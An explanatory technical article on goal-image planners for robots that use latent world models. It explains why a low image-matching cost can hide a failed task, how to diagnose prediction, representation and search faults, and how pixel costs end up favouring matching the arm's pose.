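# Visual planners that match a goal image without reaching the goal

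## What a goal-image planner computes and what counts as success

A goal-image planner is a control program that searches for actions whose predicted result looks like a given image. The user supplies this image to show the desired outcome, such as a cube at a certain spot on a table. The approach is appealing because nobody has to write a reward function (a formula that scores every situation for one particular task), and one trained model can serve many goals, as long as a camera can show them.

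The approach grew out of video prediction in robotics. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine used predicted camera images to plan robot motion in 2017, and Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Foresight*, used the same principle to make a real robot arm push objects, grasp them and handle cloth. Much of the later research predicts the internal features of a neural network instead of pixels. These features take less computation to predict and may leave out details irrelevant to the task. In both versions, the planner compares images, or numbers computed from images, and never measures whether the object is where it should be.

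### From a picture to a sequence of actions

For example, in TwoRoom, a small simulated task, a dot starts in one of two rooms separated by a wall with a single door. The goal image shows the dot in the other room.

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called a latent or an embedding. The planner runs the encoder $E$ on the current frame $o_0$ and on the goal image $o_g$, which gives $z_0 = E(o_0)$ and $z_g = E(o_g)$. A predictor $P$ takes a latent and an action and outputs an estimate of the next latent. By running the predictor again on its own output, the planner gets a forecast for a whole action sequence $a = (a_0, \dots, a_{H-1})$:

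$$\hat z_0 = z_0, \qquad \hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t).$$

The predictor receives input from real images only at the start, so any error at one step becomes part of the input to the next. The encoder and predictor together form a latent world model. Developers train the predictor, and in some systems the encoder too, on recordings of frames and actions, which need no rewards or task labels. Training minimizes the squared difference between the predicted latent and the encoding of the actual next frame.

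Neighbouring frames look nearly alike, so predicting one from the other tells us little. *DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan et al., 2024) therefore had the predictor jump several frames at a time, and later papers did the same. In most of the simulated tasks below, one predictor step covers a block of five environment actions, so $a_t$ stands for a block and a horizon $H$ of five means 25 actions.

The planner scores each candidate sequence by the distance between its predicted final latent and the goal latent, and searches for a sequence with a low score. It executes all of that sequence or only the beginning, then takes a new frame and plans again. This loop is called model-predictive control (MPC). Replanning can help the agent recover from a bad forecast, but it requires another search.

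### Three quantities, one of them available to the planner

Let $s_H$ be the physical state after the agent has really carried out the sequence $a$, let $o_H$ be the camera frame of that state, and let $s_g$ be the physical state that the user wants. The predicted cost is the planner's own score:

$$\hat c(a) = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

The achieved cost applies the same encoder and the same distance to the frame that execution produces:

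$$c(a) = \lVert E(o_H) - z_g \rVert^2 .$$

The task distance leaves the encoder out and compares physical states:

$$d(a) = D(s_H, s_g).$$

Here $D$ might be the distance in centimetres between a cube and its target. For a block that can rotate, $D$ might combine the errors in position and angle.

While it searches, the planner has only $\hat c$. Obtaining $c$ requires executing the actions in the world or in a simulator, and $d$ must be measured without the encoder, for example from the simulator's record of where the objects are. A planner that replans encodes a real frame at the start of each new search, but only after it has executed the actions that led to that frame.

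The literature has several names for the achieved cost. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) calls it the true cost, *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) calls it the environment loss, and *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls it a real-outcome cost. "True" is slightly misleading, since $c$ can be close to zero while the cube is in the wrong place.

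Neither cost has a natural unit. Their values depend on the encoder, the number of features in a latent, and whether the software sums or averages over those features. A reader can therefore interpret a predicted cost of 0.3 only by comparing it with a reference value, such as the cost of a sequence known to solve the same problem.

### Where the three come apart

The planner lowers $\hat c$, which is meant to lower $d$ as well. This works only if the forecast is right for the sequence that the search picks, the encoder distinguishes the goal state from other states, and the score improves as the agent gets nearer to the goal. Any of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

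In a prediction fault, the predicted cost is low but the achieved cost is high. Agrawal and colleagues measure this as the difference $c - \hat c$, which they call the model-simulator gap. Tian and colleagues show an example from Wall, a task much like TwoRoom. After a long search, the model predicts that the plan reaches the goal, but in the simulator the plan ends on the wrong side of the wall. They call such a plan adversarial, by analogy with an image optimized until a classifier labels it a cat, though it looks nothing like one. As with the image, the search finds these plans because it selects for low predicted cost, whether the plan is good or the model underestimates its cost.

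In a representation fault, the achieved cost is low but the task distance is large. A perfect predictor would not help, because the real frame does match the goal image under the encoder and distance being used. The clearest case is comparing raw pixels. Ebert and colleagues report that the arm and its shadows dominate pixel-by-pixel error because they are large in the image. The planner then commonly moves the arm to its position in the goal image and ignores the smaller objects that the task is about. Learned encoders can fail similarly when different physical states produce the same or nearly the same latent, which is called perceptual aliasing.

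Both faults produce a false match, in which the cost is low but the real state does not meet the goal. Executing the plan and encoding the last frame exposes a prediction fault. That check counts a representation fault as a success, so detecting one requires measuring $d$.

A guidance fault differs in that the score need not come near zero. It falls or stays flat without leading the planner toward the goal. This matters when the goal lies beyond the planning horizon, because the planner must then rank states that are all far from the goal. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, used a reproduction of a published world model to measure the squared latent distance between pairs of positions in TwoRoom. The latent distance rose with the real distance at short range, stopped rising by about 80 of the arena's length units, and fell beyond about 120. A planner that minimizes this score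 can therefore move away from a distant goal while the score improves. Walls cause a similar problem. A spot just behind a wall is close to the goal in the image but may be many steps away through the door, so image similarity ranks states differently from reachability (the number of steps needed to get from one state to another).

Plans can also fail because the search never tries a good sequence, even one that the predicted cost would have ranked above those it did try. Jia and colleagues call this a search failure. In a scoring failure, the predicted cost ranks a bad sequence that the search did try above a known solution. More search is a sensible remedy only for search failures.

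### The search

Most of these planners use the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples many action sequences, keeps the best-scoring few, and samples again around them. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, give a typical setting, with 300 sequences per round, 30 of them kept, up to 30 rounds, and a horizon of five blocks of five actions. Step by step:

1. Encode the current frame and the goal image.
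2. Set up a normal distribution over action sequences, with mean zero and variance one. If an action has two components, a plan is a list of 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 numbers.
3. Draw 300 sequences from the distribution.
4. Run the predictor five steps forward for each sequence and compute its predicted cost.
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest predicted cost, the "elites", and discard the other 270.
6. Replace the mean and the variance of the distribution with those of the elites.
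7. Return to step 3. After the thirtieth round, output the mean of the distribution as the plan.

That comes to 9,000 scored sequences and 45,000 predictor steps for one plan. Maes and colleagues ran all 30 rounds only on PushT, a block-pushing task, and stopped after 10 elsewhere, although Tian and colleagues, like Singh, ran 30 rounds on other tasks too. Other settings of "standard CEM" also vary somewhat. The planner that Jia and colleagues took from another release keeps 10 elites instead of 30 and plans six blocks ahead.

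Step 7 outputs the mean of good sequences, which the search may not have scored. If half of the elites pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, their average runs into it. This becomes less likely as the distribution narrows, but Jia and colleagues still distinguish the final mean from the best-scoring candidate sampled, and comparing results requires knowing which of the two the agent executed. CEM can also settle around a mediocre sequence, and it gets harder to use as the number of action components grows.

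Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) samples and scores action sequences as CEM does. Its basic form keeps every sequence, gives sequence $i$ a weight proportional to $\exp(-\hat c(a^{(i)})/\lambda)$, and moves the mean of the distribution to the weighted average. The smaller $\lambda$ is, the more the sequences with the lowest predicted cost dominate this average. As with CEM, some implementations execute the mean and others execute one of the sampled sequences. MPPI also favours low predicted cost, so it is vulnerable to the same model errors as CEM.

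Gradient-based planning does without a population. Encoder, predictor and distance are all differentiable, so the planner can start from a random sequence and repeatedly apply

$$a \leftarrow a - \eta \, \nabla_a \hat c(a),$$

with a step size $\eta$. This takes far fewer predictor runs than sampling. The drawback is that the slope belongs to the model and not to the world. Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons why the method has lagged behind CEM: descent moves smoothly into latents unlike any in the training data, where forecasts are poor, and training for next-step prediction does nothing to make the slope well behaved. In the tests of Zhou and colleagues, plain gradient descent solved 22% of PointMaze problems where CEM solved 80%, both without replanning.

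### The main systems

The older systems predict pixels. Ebert and colleagues' visual MPC forecasts camera frames by warping earlier ones and replans at every step. They trained its prediction network on a robot's unsupervised interaction with objects. Because of the problems with pixel error, Ebert and colleagues mostly specified goals in other ways, such as having the user click on an object and its destination.

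The latent systems are joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), which learn by predicting latents instead of images. DINO-WM, from Zhou and colleagues, uses a frozen DINOv2 encoder, pretrained on a very large image collection, and trains only the predictor. It encodes each of a frame's 14 × 14 patches as 384 numbers, so one frame becomes about 75,000 numbers. It plans with CEM and scores only the final predicted latent.

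*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces PLDM, short for planning with a latent dynamics model, which learns its encoder and predictor together. PLDM needs several added loss terms to prevent collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same latent and prediction becomes trivially perfect. Every state then matches every goal, which is the limiting case of a representation fault. PLDM sums the distance to the goal over all predicted steps, plans with MPPI and by default replans after each action.

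LeWorldModel (Maes and colleagues) also learns both parts from pixels but needs only two loss terms, one for prediction and one that pushes the latents toward a Gaussian distribution. It has about 15 million parameters and encodes each frame as 192 numbers, so planning is up to 48 times faster than with DINO-WM, and a full plan takes less than a second. The system executes all 25 planned actions before observing a new frame.

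V-JEPA 2-AC applies this method to real robot arms. Its predictor, trained on about 62 hours of recorded arm movement, works on the output of a frozen video encoder. The planner minimizes the sum of absolute, rather than squared, differences between the predicted and goal latents, and it executes one action before replanning.

JEPA-WM refers to both a general recipe and a tuned model. In *What Drives Success in Physical Planning with Joint-Embedding Predictive World Models?*, Terver, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from DINO-WM and varied the encoder, predictor, training and search one at a time. They then combined the best choices into a model that outperformed both DINO-WM and V-JEPA 2-AC. If the agent can sense its own position, the planning objective may also include a position term with a small weight, in which case the match is not purely visual. Several of the diagnostic studies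 above use the team's released checkpoints.

Larger robot systems still use this design. *RoboJEPA* (2026) plans with CEM over 1,024 candidates per round, scores them by absolute distance to the goal features, and replans after every action.

### The test tasks and their success rules

Six simulated tasks supply much of the evidence.

- Wall: an agent starts in one room and must pass through a door to a goal position in the other.
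- TwoRoom: nearly the same task from a different research group, with a dot as the agent.
- PointMaze: a ball with velocity and inertia must reach a target in a maze, under forces that the planner chooses.
- PushT: a round pusher must slide a T-shaped block into a given position and angle.
- Cube: a robot arm must pick up a cube and put it down at a target location.
- Reacher: an arm with two joints must take up a target pose, with the whole arm in place and not only its tip.

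PushT, Wall and PointMaze are the usual choices, and according to *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026), few papers on planning with JEPA models report results on anything else. All six are simple scenes compared with a kitchen or a warehouse. They are popular partly because the simulator provides the physical state, so the evaluator can compute $d$.

A benchmark defines success by applying a chosen threshold to $d$. Sobal and colleagues count a TwoRoom episode as solved if, within 200 steps, the dot comes within 1.4 pixels of the goal in an image 64 pixels wide. On PushT, the official rule bounds the joint position error of block and pusher, so an agent can place the block perfectly and still fail because the pusher is in the wrong spot. Jia and colleagues also scored the block alone, allowing 20 units of position error on a canvas of 512 and 20 degrees of rotation.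 On 64 problems, the sequences CEM found with the lowest objective value succeeded 53 times by the block-only rule and 44 times by the official one, so nine of the official failures are not evidence that the planner can't move a block.

The choice of goals matters as much. Maes and colleagues take the start frame and the goal image from the same recording, 25 steps apart, which guarantees that the goal is reachable. They allow 50 actions and each plan uses 25, so the agent gets two attempts. Other protocols set the goal 100 steps away, or allow only one plan with no correction. Success rates from different protocols can't be compared directly. With the same DINO-WM model on Wall, Zhou and colleagues report 74% when the agent executes one CEM plan to the end and 96% when it may replan.

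## Finding out why a plan that looked successful failed

After a failed episode, a developer usually has a low predicted cost $\hat c$ and a video that shows the cube in the wrong place. Either a bad forecast or a bad encoder can produce this result. To tell them apart, the developer has to restore the state in which the planner made its decision, execute some of the sequences it rejected, and compare $\hat c$, $c$ and $d$ for each.

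### Replaying the decision

The procedure needs a simulator and a log of the candidates that the search scored.

1. Restore the simulator to the moment at which the planner chose the plan. The whole physical state has to match, including velocities and contacts, which a single camera frame does not show.
2. Execute the original plan again and check that it ends where it ended before. If it does not, the restoration is faulty and the later steps mean nothing.
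3. Restore the state again before each alternative, and execute some of the other low-cost candidates and some that the search discarded. If the goal image comes from a recording, execute the recorded actions too, since they did reach the goal.
4. Encode the final frame of each run and compute its achieved cost $c$.
5. Read the task distance $d$ from the simulator.
6. Rank the sequences by $\hat c$, by $c$ and by $d$, and look for the point at which the order goes wrong.

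Suppose that plan A failed and that alternative B puts the cube on its target, so $d(B) < d(A)$. If $c(A) < c(B)$, the encoder and the planner's distance measure place the failed outcome closer to the goal even on real frames. This is a representation fault, and a perfect predictor would still have ranked A first. If $c(B) < c(A)$ but $\hat c(A) < \hat c(B)$, the real frames give the right order and the prediction reversed it. If all three quantities are lower for B but the planner still executed A, CEM's final mean may have moved away from a good candidate sampled in an early round.

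If none of the executed candidates gets near the goal, either the search missed the good sequences or no sequence of that length reaches the goal. The recorded actions, cut to the length of a plan, help to show which.

The comparison can mislead if the goal image and the final frames come from different rendering processes. In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) failed to reproduce one of their own results on Reacher when they rendered the outcomes differently from the goal. Such a mismatch can look like an encoder fault. The comparison can also mislead if the three quantities refer to different time steps. This can easily happen when the planner optimizes a long sequence but executes only its beginning, because the cost then describes a moment that the agent never reaches under that plan. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline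 Data* reports that this mismatch can make a usable model look bad, and that scoring the last executed step instead fixed planning on PushT and TwoRoom.

On a real robot, a developer cannot restore the state exactly. They can still measure $c$ and $d$ for the plan that ran, but to try an alternative they have to reset the scene by hand, and small differences in the reset may change the outcome.

### Three replayed decisions on Cube

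In *PhyLatent*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2026) replayed decisions from the first planning call of three failed Cube episodes, all run with the same LeWorldModel checkpoint. An episode succeeds if the cube comes within 4 cm of its target. The costs are the squared latent distances defined above, after 25 steps.

In one episode, the executed plan left the cube 10.00 cm from the target. The search had also scored another plan in its tenth round. When Zeng and colleagues executed that plan from the same state, the cube ended 1.49 cm from the target. The achieved cost was 207.37 for the failure and 345.24 for the success, so the encoder put the worse outcome closer to the goal image. The distance over the complete physical state, which includes the arm, was 2.026 for the failure and 0.473 for the success, so the failure's lower cost probably doesn't reflect a better final arm pose, as it might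 with raw pixels. The paper gives no predicted costs for this pair, so the predictor may also have been wrong, but correcting it would not have been enough to make the search prefer the better plan.

Another episode shows a prediction fault. The achieved costs, computed from the real frames, ranked the plans correctly, with 227.16 for the failed plan and 81.32 for an alternative that succeeded at step 22. The predicted costs were 2.87 and 55.00, which reversed the ranking because the model underestimated the failed plan's cost by about 224 and the successful plan's by only about 26.

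In the remaining episode, Zeng and colleagues changed only the appearance of the images, and the planner failed within its 50 steps. They then restored the original appearance of the current frame and the goal image for the first planning call. The physical state, the target, the model and the search's random numbers stayed the same. With this one change, the planner succeeded at step 21. The fault therefore lies in how the model responds to appearance, though the test does not show whether the encoder alone is responsible or the predictor amplifies a small shift.

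The replays also show why a fixed threshold on the achieved cost would be a poor test of success. With the same encoder but different goals, one success had a cost of 345, while two failures had lower costs of 207 and 227.

Zeng and colleagues selected these three cases as representative, all from a single checkpoint, so the cases do not establish how often each fault occurs. Because CEM executes a mean, scoring the alternative correctly would not have guaranteed that it was executed. A separate count in the same paper gives some idea of frequency. In comparisons between a physically near Cube frame and a far one, both sampled, the latent distance failed to put the near frame closer 45.5% of the time. Guessing would fail about 50% of the time. In comparisons of action outcomes that the encoder had ordered correctly, prediction did not preserve the order 14.5% of the time. These figures describe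 sampled states and actions, and the candidates in a real search may behave differently.

### Testing the ranking over many candidates

A rank test extends the replay from one pair of plans to a whole set. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, introduced two such tests. For Plan-Real Spearman, they take a start and a goal from held-out recordings and draw 64 random action sequences. They compute the predicted cost of each sequence, execute it in the simulator, and measure the task distance at the end. If $r_i$ is the rank of sequence $i$ by predicted cost and $r'_i$ its rank by task distance, the Spearman correlation for $N$ sequences without ties is

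$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - r'_i)^2}{N(N^2-1)} .$$

Spearman's $\rho$ is 1 if the two orders agree, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Plan-Real Spearman is the average of $\rho$ over 30 start-goal pairs.

The test uses ranks because CEM does. Adding 100 to every predicted cost, or doubling all of them, leaves the same 30 elites and therefore the same plan. A model can be far off in its absolute costs and choose well, or have small errors that fall exactly where they reverse the order. (MPPI is less forgiving, since its weights depend on the size of the cost differences relative to $\lambda$.)

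Min and colleagues make this precise for prediction error. Let $e_i$ be the difference between the predicted and the encoded real final latent of candidate $i$, and let $\bar e$ be its average over $K$ candidates from the same start. Then

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_i \lVert e_i\rVert^2 = \lVert \bar e\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_i \lVert e_i-\bar e\rVert^2 .$$

The term $\lVert \bar e\rVert^2$ measures the error that all candidates share. Removing this error changes the cost gap between candidates $i$ and $j$ by $2\langle \bar e, \hat z_i-\hat z_j\rangle$, which is zero if the shared error is at right angles to the difference between their predicted latents, so even a large shared error can be harmless. The shared error was larger than the rest in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting only the rest gave a better ranking and better elites than correcting the shared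 error. But when Min and colleagues executed plans from corrected LeWorldModel predictions, removing the shared error helped more on PushT and Reacher. We therefore can't tell from the average prediction loss which error to repair.

A search uses random sequences only at the start, so Wang and colleagues' CEM-stage Spearman measures the same correlation at three stages of a real 30-round CEM run, for 15 pairs of start and goal. They use 64 of the 300 candidates at the random stage (round 1) and the middle stage (round 16), and the 30 elites of the last round at the elite stage.

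They compared LeWorldModel with versions that had extra training losses. One loss trains an inverse-dynamics model, a network that infers the action from the latents before and after it. The other trains a network to infer the demonstrated action from the current latent and the goal latent. The planner and its distance stayed the same. On PushT, after one pass through the training data, the results were:

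| Training | Plan-Real | Random stage | Middle stage | Elite stage | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 0.280 | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 | 49.3% |
| With inverse-dynamics loss | 0.420 | 0.523 | 0.261 | −0.089 | 64.0% |
| With both losses | 0.412 | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 | 92.7% |

Linear probes (linear maps fitted to read physical quantities out of a latent) hardly distinguished these models, with scores differing by at most 0.03 in $R^2$, the share of variance explained. The rank test separates the original model from the other two, but those two have almost the same correlation even though their success rates differ by nearly 29 points. With one training run per version, a small gain in Plan-Real Spearman is weak evidence that a planner will succeed more often.

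The decline from the random to the elite stage has a simple explanation. Wang and colleagues show that two conditions together protect the order. The encoder must stretch physical distances by a factor between $\mu$ and $L$, and the prediction error must stay below $\varepsilon$. Candidate $i$ is then certain to rank ahead of $j$ if

$$\mu\, d_j > L\, d_i + 2\varepsilon .$$

Early candidates differ a lot, so a small error leaves many pairs in the right order. Late candidates resemble one another, and a small error can reverse their order. A correlation near zero among the elites does no harm if all of them reach the goal, but it matters a lot if only some do. To tell these cases apart, a developer should also check the elites' task distances.

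The outcome also depends on the task and on the choice of $d$. On Reacher, the correlation for LeWorldModel was still 0.220 at the elite stage. On Cube, random plans often don't touch the cube, so as many as 63 of 64 candidates tie, and Wang and colleagues report no correlation. For PushT, they add up the squared errors in position, angle and pusher velocity without weights. Positions range over hundreds of units and angles over only a few radians, so a block with the wrong rotation adds little to the total error.

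A low correlation between the predicted cost $\hat c$ and the task distance $d$ can come from either the predictor or the encoder. To tell which, Min and colleagues also ranked the same candidates by the achieved cost $c$. They used 300 candidates from the last CEM round of LeWorldModel's planner for each of 64 starts per task. Replacing predicted cost with achieved cost raised the correlation with task distance from 0.464 to 0.975 on Reacher, from 0.193 to 0.631 on PushT, and only from 0.060 to 0.300 on TwoRoom. Most of the error in ranking on Reacher therefore comes from prediction, while on PushT a good part also comes from the encoder and the distance measure used in the cost. On each task, the 30 best candidates by predicted cost and the 30 best by achieved cost shared about three or four members, compared with three expected by chance.

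In Cube, unlike in the other tasks, neither cost had a correlation of more than 0.04 with the task distance, for LeWorldModel or any of the four other models that Min and colleagues tested on the same candidates. Ties do not explain this, because the correlation for the achieved cost stayed near zero on starts where all 300 task distances differed. Even when the encoder ranked candidates by their real outcomes, its top 30 ended on average 1.3 to 1.7 cm farther from the target than the 30 that were physically best. Yet LeWorldModel solved about 64% of Cube episodes in the same study, probably because the cost is useful in earlier rounds, before the search has narrowed to these candidates. This explanation fits one of Zeng and colleagues' Cube replays, in which the achieved cost correctly separated a success found in the fourth round from the failed plan.

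### Replacing one part at a time

A wrong ranking may not be why the agent failed. Substitution tests check this by rerunning the whole planner with one part replaced and counting successes.

To test the predictor, the developer runs every candidate in the simulator and encodes each real final frame. The planner then minimizes $c$ instead of $\hat c$, with the same encoder, distance and number of candidates. Any remaining failure cannot come from prediction. The test takes a lot of computation, because a single plan can require 9,000 simulated executions.

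Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, ran it with LeWorldModel on TwoRoom and Cube, and many episodes still failed. In 86 of the 87 failed episodes on TwoRoom and 127 of the 139 on Cube, none of the candidates logged at either planning call reached the goal. They conclude that the search is the bottleneck.

That conclusion goes further than the test allows, because the distance also determines where CEM looks. If it steers the search to the wrong region, later rounds will contain no good candidates, however many the planner samples. This seems possible from the logs, because whenever a population contained any goal-reaching candidates, they made up about 93 to 95% of it, which is typical of a search that has already narrowed. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) studies the same model on TwoRoom and attributes the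 failures to the distance. In every failed episode the agent got stuck far from the goal, where the paper's cost maps show separate low-cost regions. A different distance worked better than the original even when the simulator made the predictions, and quadrupling the number of candidates did not make up for using the original. The distance is therefore probably responsible for at least part of what looks like a search failure on TwoRoom, but the question is more open for Cube.

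The developer can test the distance by replacing it. They fit a probe that reads the physical state from a latent, apply it to the predicted final latent and the goal latent, and score the candidate by the distance between the two decoded states. The encoder, predictor and search stay the same. If success rises, the latent contained the needed information but the original distance did not reflect it. Singh fitted a linear probe on 350 rendered TwoRoom positions, which recovered held-out positions with an $R^2$ of 0.992, and planning with the decoded positions reached far more of the distant goals. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) instead uses a small neural network to decode each predicted latent and scores the result against a goal given as a physical state rather than an image.

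If planning with the distance between probe-estimated positions does not help, the original distance may still be the cause of the failure. A probe fitted to latents of real frames may be inaccurate on predicted latents, and a straight-line distance between positions still ignores walls. It is worth checking the probe on predicted latents before ruling out the original distance.

Replacing the planner can also help show why a plan failed. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* defines a search error as a failure that another planner would avoid with the same model, cost function and budget. By this definition, at least 55% of the reported failures it examines are search errors, with a lower confidence limit of 38%. On Wall, a different planner removed 11 of DINO-WM's 13 failures, while a newer predictor removed two. A failure that no tested planner avoids could still be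 a search error, because an untested planner might avoid it.

A last test combines the substitutions, using the simulator as the predictor and $d$ as the score. The encoder, latent distance and learned predictor then don't affect which plan is chosen, so a remaining failure comes from the search, the horizon or the way $d$ measures progress. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that even a perfect simulator fails when the target can't be reached within the horizon.

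The following table starts from what a developer is likely to see first.

| Symptom | Likely fault | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Low predicted cost, high achieved cost | Predictor | Plan with the simulator as predictor |
| Low achieved cost, large task distance | Encoder or distance | Fit a probe for the missing quantity |
| Accurate probe, but the achieved cost ranks outcomes badly | Distance | Plan with the decoded physical distance |
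| Nearly equal costs for very different plans | Collapsed encoder | Compare the latents of physically different frames |
| A rejected candidate is better by all three quantities | Search, often its final averaging | Execute the best-scoring candidate instead of the mean |
| No candidate comes near the goal | Search, distance or horizon | Execute the recorded actions, then plan with the simulator and the task distance |
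| A change of colour or lighting changes the plan | Sensitivity to appearance | Replay the decision with the original appearance |
| Full plans reach the goal, but the agent replans early and never arrives | Cost refers to a step that the agent does not execute | Score the last executed step |

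## Specifying the goal with an image

A user who wants a cube on the left side of a table can photograph the table with the cube there. The photograph also records the pose of the robot arm, the position of every other object and the direction of the light. A planning objective that compares whole images penalizes a difference in any of these. In one of the Cube replays, a change in appearance alone made the planner fail. *Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports that even small changes to a goal image can redirect a latent planner.

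The photograph also leaves out whatever a camera cannot record, including velocities, contacts, the weight of the cube and the contents of a closed drawer. To photograph the open drawer as a goal, the user must already know what is inside.

The planner has a similar problem with things it has not seen yet. *EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to find a fridge outside its field of view. Many futures fit what the robot has seen, but a model like LeWorldModel predicts only one. If the fridge stood on the right in the training data, the model predicts a fridge on the right, and turning right gets a low predicted cost even when the fridge is on the left. EpicWorldModel instead samples several futures for each action sequence and, during CEM planning, gives a bonus to sequences whose sampled outcomes differ, which makes the robot go and look. This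 improved success by up to 22% over LeWorldModel on tasks with hidden goals.

### Why the arm outweighs the object

In a 10,000-pixel image, the arm might cover 1,000 pixels (10%) and a cube 50 (0.5%). If the planner minimizes the number of pixels that differ from the goal image, a misplaced object adds differing pixels both where it is and where it should be. A misplaced cube therefore adds 100 and a misplaced arm adds 2,000.

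The table gives three costs for each of five outcomes. The first uses a goal photo that includes the arm, the second uses a goal photo without the arm, and the third uses the photo without the arm but skips every pixel the arm covers.

| Outcome | Photo with arm | Photo without arm | Arm pixels skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm posed as in the first photo, cube not moved | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Cube on target, arm elsewhere in view | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
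| Arm out of view, cube not moved | 1,100 | 100 | 100 |
| Arm hides the misplaced cube, target spot visible | 2,050 | 1,050 | 50 |
| Arm hides both the misplaced cube and the target spot | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

When the photo includes the arm, the complete solution still has the lowest cost, zero. But if the arm and cube both start in the wrong place, the cost is 2,100, and the planner can remove 95% of it by moving the arm alone. A plan that delivers the cube has a lower cost than one that only poses the arm if it leaves the arm overlapping its outline in the photo by more than 95%. Making the cube brighter does not help much, because with squared errors its contrast with the table would have to be about 4.5 times the arm's before the two plans had equal cost.

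Taking the arm out of the goal photo makes things worse, because the arm then adds a penalty of 1,000 wherever the camera sees it. The planner can lower the total penalty more by withdrawing the arm than by pushing the cube.

Ebert and colleagues reported the first effect, arm-matching. *Know Thyself* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes it too, and also reports the second effect. When the goal images showed only the object, the paper's pixel-cost planners tended to pull the arm back to its base. Some earlier systems avoided this by keeping the robot out of every image, but then the arm has to enter, act and leave at each step, which is very slow and rules out tasks that need continuous motion.

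Hu and colleagues skip the arm's pixels instead. A robot measures its own joint angles precisely, so a program can project the arm's known 3D shape through a calibrated camera and mark the pixels it covers. Their robot-aware cost has two parts:

$$C = \lambda \lVert \hat r - r_g \rVert + \lVert \hat o_w - o_{w,g} \rVert .$$

Here $\hat r$ and $r_g$ are the predicted and desired robot positions, for example of the gripper, and $\hat o_w$ and $o_{w,g}$ are the predicted image and the goal image without the robot's pixels. Setting $\lambda$ to zero removes the robot term, so the planner no longer accounts for where the arm ends up. Hu and colleagues did this for pushing. For picking up and placing a block, they gave the two terms roughly equal weight and supplied three goal images, one each for picking, lifting and placing. With the robot term alone, the planner optimized the arm's position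 without regard to the block.

One experiment tested the cost function alone by using the simulator as the predictor on 100 pushing tasks. The target was 10 cm away, and success meant ending within 1 cm of it. The robot-aware cost succeeded in 95% of the tasks and the pixel cost in 16%. Since prediction was perfect, the difference comes from the cost function.

They also tested learned predictors on robot arms that were absent from the training data. With the pixel cost, both an ordinary predictor and a robot-aware one, which handles the robot separately, failed in all 20 simulated pushes and all 30 real ones. With the robot-aware cost, the ordinary predictor succeeded in 12 of the simulated pushes and 6 of the real ones, and the robot-aware predictor succeeded in 18 and 22. When the goal images showed a human arm, whose pixels an annotator had marked by hand, the robot-aware cost succeeded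 on all five and the pixel cost on none.

The gap was much smaller on the robot that supplied the training data, where the ordinary predictor with the pixel cost solved 86 of 100 simulated pushes and the full robot-aware system solved 92. This seems to conflict with the 16% above, but the success criteria differ. These pushes counted if the block came within 5 cm of a target 10 cm away, so a rough push in the right direction was often enough. The pixel cost may therefore look adequate until the task requires precision or the arm looks unfamiliar.

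Masking out the arm does not help with tasks that have several stages. If the gripper must first travel to a cube, the masked cost stays at 100 until the cube moves, so it gives the search no direction. Including the arm makes the cost favor the wrong motion. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation*, observed that when a robot should take an object from A to B, planning with pixel distance usually moves it straight to B. The arm looks more like the goal image once it reaches B, while going to A first temporarily makes the match worse.

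Their remedy uses a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, to identify the next object to approach and the objects to avoid. A tracker follows these objects and the gripper through the predicted frames. The added cost is the gripper's distance to the next object minus its distance to the obstacles. At each step, the vision-language model selects this cost, the pixel cost or an equal mix of the two. The arm now goes to A first if the model picks the right object. The subtracted term also keeps rewarding distance from an obstacle even when the gripper is already well clear of it.

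### Marking the object that matters

In early visual MPC, the user specified the goal more directly, by clicking on the object and its destination. The predictor warps earlier frames to produce later ones, so the planner could move the marked point by the same shifts. Because the shifts are uncertain, this gives a map $P_t$ of the probability that the point is at each position at step $t$.

The first version scored a plan by the probability that the point ended exactly on the goal $g$. For a distant goal, this probability is close to zero for nearly every plan, whether the object comes halfway or does not move. Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2017), in *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections*, replaced it with the expected distance, summed over the predicted steps:

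$$c = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{d_t \sim P_t} \lVert d_t - g \rVert_2 .$$

A plan that brings the object halfway now scores better than one that leaves it in place. With the same predictor, this change reduced the average final distance from 25.9 to 9.2 pixels for objects the robot had trained with, in images 64 pixels wide. Random actions left the object 29.4 pixels away. For new objects the distance fell from 24.6 to 17.5 pixels.

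Marked points fail when the arm passes in front of them. The older predictor overwrote the hidden object with the arm, and the point's probability then moved with the arm. The prediction could therefore falsely show the object reaching the goal when only the arm had. Ebert and colleagues identified this as a major cause of failed plans and gave the predictor access to the first real frame, from which it can restore an object after the arm has passed. *Visual Foresight* includes a test in which the robot must push one object around another without disturbing it. With the older predictor, the robot moved the object an average of 0.8 pixels closer to its goal, compared with 10.6 pixels with the new one.

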